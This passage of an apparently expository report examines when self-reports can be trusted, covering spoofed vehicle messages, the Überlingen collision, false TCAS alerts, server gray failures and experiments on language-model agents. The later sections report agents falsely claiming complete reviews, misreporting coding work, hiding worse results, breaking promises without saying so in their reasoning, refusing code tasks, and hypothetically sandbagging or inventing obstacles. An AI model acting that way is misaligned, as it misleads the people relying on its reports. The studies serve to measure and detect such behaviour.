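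Cars can also share what their sensors detect, so that other cars can combine the observations. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) divides the road into small cells and uses Bayes' theorem to estimate whether each one is occupied. If two cars are each right 90% of the time and disagree about a cell that was equally likely to be occupied or free, the estimated probability that it is occupied is 0.5. The disagreement therefore shows up as uncertainty about the cell, and this uncertainty matters much more if the cell is just ahead of the car than if it is 200 m away.

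This method also allows cross-checks. If a car reports that it is standing in a spot two others can see clearly, both should detect it there. In a simulated roundabout, one car alone detected 82% of the occupied cells, and six cars together detected 94%. The experiment varied the errors in the cars' positions but did not include cars that sent deliberately false reports.

### What happens when cars act on false messages

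Most of the VeReMi results come from recorded messages, so they can't show what a receiver would have done next. Gaber and colleagues built a simulation in which cars act on messages while traffic is moving. It includes 76 types of attack in nine groups, among them false positions, speeds and vehicle sizes.

Each run simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 cars, of which 374 (20%) were attackers. Another 150 cars adjusted their speed according to the messages they received. The researchers ran the same traffic once without attacks, once with each group of attacks and once with all of them.

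| Attack | Collisions | Collisions in which a car was acting on an attacked message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Speed | 105 | 17 |
| False identities | 76 | 7 |
| Heading | 75 | 0 |
| Position | 74 | 1 |
| Vehicle size | 66 | 0 |
| All groups together | 66 | 7 |
| Flooding | 65 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| Replayed data | 61 | 0 |
| Attacks on safety applications | 60 | 1 |

Only the speed attacks clearly increased collisions. They added 39, while every other attack changed the total by 10 or fewer. If collisions were independent, the difference between two runs with the same underlying risk would have a standard deviation of about 11. Four totals were lower than the total without attacks, but differences this small are not evidence that those attacks made driving safer.

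Even for the speed attacks, only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car that was acting on an attacked message at the time. Some of the others may have been indirect effects of the attacks, but the study used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so it can't separate such effects from chance.

Attacks can also increase danger without changing the collision total. With all the attacks combined, the total was the same as with none, but the number of encounters in which two cars came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 859.

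In one crash, a stationary car reported that it was travelling at 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind was barely moving, but its software used this false report to calculate that it could safely speed up, and set a target of 18 m/s. Two seconds later, the car hit the stationary one at 6.6 m/s.

The checks described earlier could have exposed this report. The sender's position wasn't changing, which contradicted its reported speed, and a radar would have found a stationary car ahead. But no car in the simulation ran a detector, and the researchers had switched off the simulator's safe-speed check while a car was following a command based on messages. The results therefore show what can happen to cars that trust messages completely. Even without an attack, the simulation produced 66 collisions in an hour, so it is far from ordinary traffic and can't be used to predict accident rates.

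### When an honest car passes on a false picture

In another sequence from the same study, a deceived car misled a third one without sending anything false. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. A nearby car accepted the report and began to move, then correctly reported its movement in its next status message. A third car received that message less than a second after the attacker's and also began to accelerate.

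A detector would have had no reason to flag the second car's message, because it was true. The position and speed it reported were consistent, and a radar would have confirmed them. The third car wrongly inferred from this message that it had a reason to move, when the second car had moved only in reaction to a false one.

The third car could also treat the two messages as separate evidence that traffic was moving, even though both came from one source. To avoid this, a receiver needs to know why the sender acted as it did, but a status message doesn't include that. VeReMi NextGen can't reproduce this error because its attacks were added to the messages after the simulation had finished, so no car could react to them.

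### Which checks carry over to software agents

Checks for implausible values also work in software. If agent B reports that it has copied 12,000 records from a table that contains 9,000, agent A can reject the claim. A can also check B's report against its own knowledge of the system, as a car checks messages against its map. For example, B can't have changed a table that it has no permission to write to.

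Comparing a report with earlier ones is less effective at detecting false reports from software. A car can't jump 60 m in a second, but a program may really go from 0% to 100% complete between two messages. A can still notice if B first reports 400 copied records and later only 350. But B can invent steady progress as easily as the drifting car can invent a steady series of positions.

A can check B's report against the database's connection list, much as a car can check another vehicle's message against its own radar. Independent observation is the most useful check in both settings, but A needs access to the system B is reporting on. Measuring signal strength or testing whether a claimed position is in view has no direct equivalent when the claim is about finished work.

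Comparing reports from different agents can reveal a false one if the software enforces a rule as strict as the fact that two cars can't occupy the same space. If only one agent at a time can hold a lock on a file and two claim to hold it, at least one is wrong. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence, because they may share an error.

ETSI also describes a check on whether senders act as if their own warnings were true. A car that warns of bad weather should also slow down. Similarly, if B reports that a service has failed but keeps sending it new work, A has reason to doubt the report. The check doesn't require a physical world, but A must be able to see what B does next.

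## What happened in aircraft, ships and servers that rely on self-reports

Researchers who simulate traffic know which messages are false because they choose them. After a real accident, investigators have to work out who reported what, who believed it and what was true. Aviation has some of the best records for this because airliners carry flight recorders and broadcast much of what they do.

### How airliners avoid each other

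The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic controllers and is the last safeguard against a mid-air collision if air traffic control fails. About once a second, it sends a radio query, and the *transponder* on each nearby aircraft replies automatically.

TCAS measures the other aircraft's distance itself, from the time between query and reply, which grows by about 12 microseconds per nautical mile (1.85 km). It estimates direction from the angle at which the reply arrives, but the estimate can be wrong by up to 27 degrees. It can't measure the other aircraft's altitude, so it uses the altitude given in the reply, which comes from that aircraft's altimeter.

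TCAS relies on the other aircraft to report its altitude but measures the distance itself. That measurement still depends on a reply, so TCAS can't detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, whereas a car's radar can detect an object that sends nothing. TCAS also can't authenticate the replies it receives.

TCAS divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate how much time is left before they meet. Two airliners closing at 710 knots cover 7 nautical miles in about 35 seconds. At cruising height, TCAS warns the pilots of traffic when about 48 seconds are left. At about 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

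If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The first system to choose a direction transmits it, and the other has to choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the one with the higher identification number switches. The transmitted direction is a credible statement of intention by Farrell and Rabin's tests, since neither side gains by misleading the other. But TCAS only announces the manoeuvre, and the pilots have to carry it out.

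### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

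| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot begins to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's pilot begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
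| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The investigators found no evidence that either TCAS had malfunctioned. The two systems had coordinated for the Tupolev to climb, but its crew was already following the controller's instruction to descend. When the copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

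The crew's written guidance prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but the description of TCAS in the operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU listed unclear and contradictory rules, including international ones, among the causes.

The controller also lacked information. TCAS advisories did not appear on the controller's screen, and the Boeing's radio report partly overlapped with a call from a third aircraft on another frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the screen's visual collision warning, and the system did not indicate that it was off. A controller who didn't know this could easily have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that there was no danger.

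### What changed after Überlingen

In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Pilots must now do so unless it would endanger the aircraft. When two TCAS units agree on directions, each crew can therefore rely more on the other to carry out its part.

Engineers also changed TCAS. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots by Europe's air traffic organisation, version 7.0 did not reverse an advisory while two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. This contributed to the Überlingen collision, because TCAS kept issuing a descend advisory to the Boeing while the Tupolev was also descending.

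Version 7.1 can detect this situation and reverse the advisory. It no longer relies on the other aircraft to do what its system announced, and checks what the aircraft does. A European Union (2025) regulation requires version 7.1 or a newer system, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers.

### An aircraft nobody could see

Because pilots have to obey TCAS, a false advisory can disrupt flights immediately. On 1 March 2025, TCAS alerted ten aircraft approaching Washington National Airport to traffic that nobody could see. Eight of them received resolution advisories, and three broke off their landings. The alerts continued for three hours.

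The crews followed the advisories, and no aircraft came too close to another, according to OPSGROUP, an association for flight operations staff. Obeying was reasonable even though the alerts were false. If ignoring a true advisory is 10,000 times as harmful as obeying a false one, a pilot should obey whenever more than about one advisory in 10,000 is true. The design of TCAS also limits the harm from a false advisory. For example, it doesn't issue descend advisories when an aircraft is less than about 1,100 feet above the ground.

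*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the events from radio recordings and 110 messages that the aircraft automatically broadcast about their advisories. After Überlingen, the BFU had called for aircraft to send such messages to controllers. The unseen aircraft's altitude was 2,300 feet in 106 of the messages and 2,500 feet in the other four, which all came from the same airliner and probably contained transmission errors. The median reported distance to it was only 370 metres.

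Longo and colleagues considered several explanations:

- A fault in the airliners was unlikely, because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all showed the same pattern.
- A stationary object couldn't explain the reported distances, because no single point was close enough to all the airliners.
- A real aircraft would have had to accompany one airliner after another. The pilots could see for at least three nautical miles but saw nothing, and the controllers had no radar return.
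- A drone would have been harder to see, but it would have had to fly at about 80 metres per second and keep to the same altitude.

They concluded that the most likely source was a fixed transmitter on the ground and that the reported distances were false. *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, a separate analysis by Hoag and Sirigu for the flight-tracking company Aireon, also found a constant altitude of 2,300 feet and ruled out some common TCAS errors. But Hoag and Sirigu wrote that they could not tell for certain from the data whether the source was in the air or on the ground.

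The alerts on the ten aircraft probably all came from one transmitter, so they were not ten independent pieces of evidence. What the pilots saw and the controllers' radar were better evidence because neither depended on that signal.

### How precisely the transmitter was located

Longo and colleagues then estimated the transmitter's location. Their program starts with 1,000 possible locations and scores each by how well it fits the reported directions and distances. It gradually replaces low-scoring locations with new ones near the best. In simulations of the kind of transmission they considered most likely, the median error was 855 metres.

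For Washington, the best estimate of the transmitter's location was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, the restricted airspace around the vice president's residence. The paper gives P-56B a likelihood 94.1% as high as that of the most probable location. This is not a 94% chance that the transmitter was in P-56B, although the conference slides by Longo and colleagues describe it that way.

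The paper also reports that data from the first two aircraft would have narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes. But by the method's estimate, there was only a 33% chance that the transmitter was in that area.

The method assumes a single transmitter that doesn't move. When the simulated transmitter moved, the median size of the 33% region grew from about 5 to 155 square kilometres. The region for Washington was much smaller than that, which supports the idea that the transmitter there was fixed.

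### Who caused the Washington alerts

In April 2025, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, citing a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing, wrote that the FAA's analysis of radio signals had traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The Secret Service had allegedly operated the system outside agreed limits and without notifying the FAA.

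At a Senate hearing the previous month, Senator Ted Cruz blamed counter-drone testing by the Secret Service and the Navy in the frequency band that TCAS uses. The FAA's acting head confirmed this, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*.

According to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*, the Secret Service said it had not tested any drone systems in the Washington area that day. This denial doesn't rule out operational use of a counter-drone system, and the two House members had asked whether the system was being tested or was responding to a threat.

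Longo and colleagues argue that the events are consistent with a deliberate attack, but acknowledge that finding a transmitter doesn't show who operated it or why. An attacker could have placed one near a government site to cast suspicion on the government. According to their 2026 slides, the FAA had still not published an official explanation. The evidence for a ground transmitter is therefore stronger than the evidence for an attack, and the FAA's statements suggest that the source was a government counter-drone system.

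### Honest senders that are wrong together

Aircraft also use a system called ADS-B to broadcast their positions without waiting for a query. These positions usually come from satellite navigation, such as GPS. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals, while *spoofing* imitates them so that a receiver calculates the wrong position.

Aireon's *Observations of trends in GPS anomalies affecting aviation* (2025) describes jamming and spoofing in conflict regions that are probably aimed at military targets but now affect civil aircraft. OPSGROUP reports that interference has degraded navigation and ADS-B tracking and disabled systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Interference can therefore affect an aircraft's position reports and one of its safety systems at the same time.

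An aircraft with a spoofed receiver accurately reports the position it has calculated, but that position is wrong. Nearby aircraft may have the same error, and then their reports will agree with its own.

To detect the error, a receiver needs evidence that doesn't depend on satellite navigation, such as radar or TCAS's own distance measurements. Some TCAS units use ADS-B positions to track distant aircraft, which reduces the number of radio queries. They check these positions once a minute while the other aircraft is far away, and every ten seconds when it is close in either distance or altitude. When it is close in both, TCAS stops relying on the broadcasts and measures the distance every second.

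Aireon, which sells aircraft-tracking data, presented another method at a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The method calculates each aircraft's position without GPS, using satellites that receive its ADS-B signals, and compares the result with the position the aircraft reported.

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which also depends on satellite navigation. On 17 June 2025, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided in the Gulf of Oman during a period of widespread interference. Two days earlier, *Front Eagle*'s AIS signal had placed it on land in Iran. But the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates said preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, and did not attribute the collision to interference.

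In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The maritime analytics company Windward inferred from the ship's AIS track that GPS interference was the cause, but this is not the finding of an official investigation. An erratic track shows that a ship's reported position was wrong, but not that the crew relied on it, since they may have been navigating by radar or by sight.

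### Servers that report themselves healthy

Servers in a data centre often send a *heartbeat*, a short message every few seconds, to show that they are running. If the heartbeats stop, a monitoring program treats the server as failed. But the part of the software that sends heartbeats may keep working after the part that handles requests has stalled.

*Gray Failure* (Huang et al., 2017) describes a type of failure seen in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In a gray failure, programs that use a component encounter errors or delays while the component's monitor detects no problem.

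In one case, a storage server was running out of space, but a bug in its resource reports hid this from the program that assigned work. The program kept sending it data, and the server repeatedly crashed and restarted. Eventually the system took it out of service and copied its data to other servers. This pushed more servers into the same condition and led to a major outage. Restarting or replacing a server can spread a fault if the monitoring system misidentifies the cause.

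Huang and colleagues recommend bringing the monitor's view closer to that of the component's users. In a 2018 follow-up, they built a tool called Panorama that collects evidence from programs as they call one another. The researchers reproduced 15 real-world gray failures, and Panorama detected each one in less than 7 seconds. Existing methods detected only one of the 15 within 300 seconds.

Agents can use the same approach. If agent B reports that it is working normally, agent A can ask the agents that depend on B whether they are receiving usable results.

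A user's complaint can also be wrong, for instance if the user's own network connection is faulty. Suppose each of 20 users has a 1% chance of wrongly complaining about a healthy server in a given minute. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false complaint is 18%, so a single complaint is weak evidence. The chance of three or more is only about 0.1%. The monitor should collect reports from users who reach the server by different routes, because their errors are more likely to be independent.

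### Why incidents don't reveal how often reports are false

An incident can show that a failure is possible and how it develops, but estimating the rate of false reports also requires data on the cases in which nothing went wrong. The Überlingen investigation doesn't show how often crews had ignored TCAS without colliding. Similarly, the gray failures in Panorama's test show how quickly a detector can detect such failures, but not how common they are.

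The Washington alerts stood out because the area normally has fewer than three resolution advisories a month, according to Hoag and Sirigu. A single false advisory in a busier area might go unnoticed. Hoag and Sirigu counted more than 5,000 advisories worldwide in February 2025, but this total doesn't separate true advisories from false ones.

Investigators can sometimes estimate how common a fault is by examining similar equipment that was not involved in an accident. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that FAA ground stations had received no ADS-B data from the helicopter for 730 days. The Army sometimes flew with ADS-B deliberately switched off, but the NTSB also looked for a technical fault.

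The NTSB's chair told the Senate hearing that the agency had checked the battalion's other 24 helicopters. All nine of the newer M models transmitted when their crews switched ADS-B on, but eight of the 15 older L models did not. Those eight had stopped transmitting at some point between May and November 2023, and the NTSB did not yet know why. In this battalion, a switch set to "on" was therefore poor evidence that an L model was broadcasting its position.

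## Experiments on how accurately language-model agents report on themselves

Experiments with language-model agents can measure how often their reports are false, a rate that accident records don't provide. The software around an agent can log every file it opens and every command it runs, so researchers can compare the agent's account with the log. They can also count how often an agent succeeds when it predicts success, and how often it keeps a promise.

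### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five reviewing tasks. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud configuration, judge whether a payments service was ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog. Each task involved between 100 and 519 files. The researchers asked the agents to state what their reviews had covered and did not pressure them to exaggerate.

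Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. A file counted as covered if the agent, or any subagent it used, saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%).

Smyth and colleagues sorted these incomplete reviews into three groups:

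- In an *overclaim*, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In an *omission*, it made no such claim but didn't disclose the gap.
- In an *admission*, it disclosed that it hadn't covered every file.

They call overclaims and omissions *misleading*. Together these made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
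| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
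| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

Claude Opus 5 misled least often, in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna most often, in 96.2%. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim, but it usually did not mention that its review was incomplete.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false sentences. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them.

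The researchers planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that covered every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that overclaimed missed 58.2%. Agents that warned the reader about gaps in their work missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of these warnings came from the proof review, where the errors were hard to find.

An agent can truthfully claim full coverage after a shallow review. In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, the agent saw fewer than half of the lines.

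In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files covered from 86.9% to 97.3% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Most of this rise came from the Claude models, because the GPT models' incomplete reviews were nearly always misleading in both conditions. Because fewer reviews were incomplete, a receiver would still get a misleading report less often with subagents, in about 30% of runs compared with 46% without them.

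Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, though they didn't test this. OpenAI had earlier got its o3 model to make fewer false claims by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of the reviews they didn't complete.

### False claims about ordinary coding work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against the record of the preceding work. They found that 162 of the reports (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more. The 37.2% rate isn't comparable with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench because it covers both finished and unfinished work and counts any false claim about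 the work, not just claims about how many files the agent read.

To see what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers separately examined 339 claims from cases in which an agent backed down after a user challenged it. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The others misreported an observation, gave an unsupported technical explanation, or attached real evidence to the wrong thing. This sample leaves out errors that no user noticed.

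Many of the false reports included real evidence. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository. The changes reached the right one only after the user questioned the report. Another agent reported that its fix was running in production and healthy. The health check was real, but it had run on the previous version.

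The same thing could happen in the migration example. If agent B says it has stopped writing and quotes an empty connection list, agent A should check that the list describes the right database and that B produced it after its last write.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to compare each claim with the work record. In a test on 2,356 claims, it flagged 87.0% of the unfaithful ones and 2.2% of the faithful ones. An unfaithful claim was therefore about 39 times as likely to be flagged as a faithful one. If the detector doesn't flag a claim, the odds that the claim is unfaithful fall by a factor of about 7.5. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 59.7% of them.

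These rates depend on the researchers' labels being correct. The detector also needs the work record, which a receiver in another organisation may not have.

### Why an admission can deserve more weight

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the builders' final reports with records of what the builders had done.

| What the report said | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
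|---|---|---|
| The work was complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work was partly complete or had failed | 21 | 0 |

If both kinds of report were equally unreliable, all nine contradictions would fall among the completion claims only about 1.6% of the time. But the sample is small, and even if 13% of admissions were false, there would be a 5% chance of finding no false ones among 21.

Some of the false completion claims described an earlier version of the work. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. Wang and colleagues counted a claim as false only if it contradicted the builder's own record, not if the work later failed hidden tests. Even the best builder averaged only 19.1 out of 100 on those tests when creating agents from scratch, so many of the other 31 completion claims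 may have described work that didn't meet the requirements.

An admission is stronger evidence because an agent usually has little to gain from inventing a gap. Suppose B admits a gap in 20% of incomplete reviews, about the rate in OverclaimBench, and wrongly reports one in 1% of complete reviews. An admission then multiplies the odds that the review is incomplete by 20. Without an admission, the odds fall only slightly, to about 0.81 (0.80/0.99) times their earlier value.

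This reasoning fails if B would rather avoid the job, since B then gains by claiming that something went wrong. An admission also doesn't show that the rest of the report is accurate. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 disclosed which parts of the cloud configuration it had searched only for particular problems. It had opened the file containing the planted defect but didn't report the defect.

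### Predictions of success

Researchers can test an agent's claim that it can do a task by asking for its probability of success and then letting it try. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this with 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model they tested overestimated how many it would solve.

In a second experiment, each model received a series of nine contract offers. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one, and it had a 50% chance of solving each task, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average. The models made reasonable decisions given their estimates of their own chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

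After seeing the results of its earlier contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing. If A tells B how B's earlier jobs turned out, some models will therefore make better decisions, but others may ignore the information.

Models' estimates of their chance of success didn't reliably become more accurate as they got further into a task. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

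In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a solution to each of 100 software problems. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
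| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models also estimated their chances before starting. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the problems, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. A receiver that trusted the three models because they agreed would usually have been wrong.

### When an overconfident estimate is still useful

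An agent is well *calibrated* if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success. It has good *discrimination* if it gives higher estimates to tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other.

Suppose B predicts 90% for each of 50 tasks and completes 30 of them, then predicts 80% for another 50 and completes 10. Its estimates are far too high, but A can use this record to read "90%" as 60% and "80%" as 20%, and then give B only the tasks it rates at 90%. By contrast, an agent that completes 40% of its tasks and predicts 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help A choose between tasks.

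A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. B's estimates in the example score about 0.71.

Most models in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment scored above 0.5, so their estimates contained some information. Kaddour and colleagues found little information in the estimates agents made when reviewing finished work, which scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates that agents made before starting scored slightly higher, between 0.53 and 0.64, even though the agents had less information. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. But they tested only 100 problems, so the difference could be due to chance.

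A score of 0.64 is still low. If Claude Opus 4.5 had used its estimates to label tasks "likely to succeed" or "likely to fail", and had labeled 64% of its successes and 64% of its failures correctly, a "likely to succeed" label would have a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. That would raise the probability of success from 27% to about 40%.

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The share of incorrect solutions that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for correct and incorrect solutions, so A could get the same benefit by adjusting the original estimates. For the other two models, estimates fell more for incorrect solutions. That would make the estimates better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the differences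 were again small enough to be due to chance.

Asking about something other than confidence may give A more information. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and rate their work on several scales. Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. The best scale for each model beat confidence by an average of 0.07 to 0.10 on the same measure of discrimination. However, the researchers chose that scale after seeing the results, so a receiver that has to choose in advance should expect a smaller gain. Their results suggest asking about effort for reasoning tasks, and about ability or confidence for factual recall tasks.

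### Training an agent to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state its chance of success at every step of a task. If *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the training reward included

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This formula rewards honest estimates because an agent's average score is highest when it reports its true probability. If that probability is 0.3, reporting 0.3 averages 0.79, while reporting 0.9 averages only 0.43.

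In simulated household tasks, training cut the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The agent completed as many tasks as before.

Discrimination scores also rose, from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85, on recorded attempts in three simulated environments. But a simple formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments, so some of the apparent self-knowledge came from how far the attempt had progressed. After Hathidara corrected for this, the trained agent still scored 0.63–0.81, while the untrained one scored close to 0.5.

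The trained agent was better at recognising hard tasks than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This weakness matters to a receiver that has already chosen the task and needs to know whether an attempt worked. The study used a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show how much those models would gain from the same training.

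### Promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they have publicly announced. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and six games with three to five players. Each model was given the rules and what every player had announced, then chose its actual move. Each game had only one round, and nobody could punish a broken promise.

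In one game, each player starts with five tokens and can contribute any number of them to a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players divide it equally. With five players, a contributor gets back only 0.3 of each token it puts in, so breaking a promise to contribute benefits that player and harms the others. In another game, players choose whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. If all five have announced that they will stay home, one can go after all without making anyone worse off.

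Across all the games, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. They did so most often when it benefited them without harming the group.

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did this when possible |
|---|---|
| Benefits the model without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Benefits the model but harms the group | 38.4% |
| Benefits the group but not the model | 27.7% |
| Benefits neither | 19.3% |

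The last row shows that models sometimes broke promises when nobody gained. Shi and colleagues attribute some of these cases to apparent mistakes about the games' thresholds. A receiver should still ask whether the sender gains by breaking its word, as signalling theory suggests, but a sender can also break a promise by mistake when it would do better to keep it.

The researchers assigned these promises to the models and told them in the prompt to maximise their payoff. Models might keep promises more often if they chose to make them or expected to deal with the same players again. The students in Charness's prisoner's dilemma also broke most of their promises, so this behaviour isn't unique to language models.

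Most of the models seldom wrote in their reasoning that the move they chose broke a promise. A monitor that looks for deliberate deceit in an agent's reasoning would therefore miss many broken promises. Comparing the promise with the action would reveal them, but only after the agent has acted.

### Advice when interests conflict

Models can also be more honest than game theory predicts from their incentives. In the cheap-talk experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, described earlier, models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Without the conflict of interest, every model reported the true value exactly.

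The more advanced models could be vague. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, models trained to reason before answering used a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while other models almost never did. A prompt can therefore make a model much less open, and a receiver usually can't see the sender's prompt.

These results are compatible with the broken promises, because a model can describe its situation openly and still choose the move that benefits it most. A should therefore not take B's accurate reports about the database as evidence that B will keep a promise not to write to it.

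### Poorer work that the agent does not disclose

A report can also leave out poor results that the agent has recorded. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to improve an existing agent over several rounds. The second round's version had the best average score on the practice tasks, so it became the final one. The model had noted that scores fell on four tasks in that round, including one that dropped from 97 points to 0, but its final report left this out. On hidden tasks, the new version averaged 40.6 points, compared with 55.8 for the original agent.

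An agent might also try less hard at some jobs without saying so. Suppose B completes 16% of the items in most jobs, but only 10% of equally hard items for a client it would rather not help.

A could learn almost nothing from a single failure. B fails 90% of the items for that client and 84% of the others, so a failure is only 1.07 times as likely when B is holding back. If the items were independent, A would need about 500 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A would also have to change only the client's name between the two kinds, because a gap between two different jobs might just mean that one is harder.

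B could also hide its reluctance by inventing an obstacle. If B says it couldn't finish a job because a file was missing, A should check whether the file is there.

### From a measured rate to a likelihood ratio

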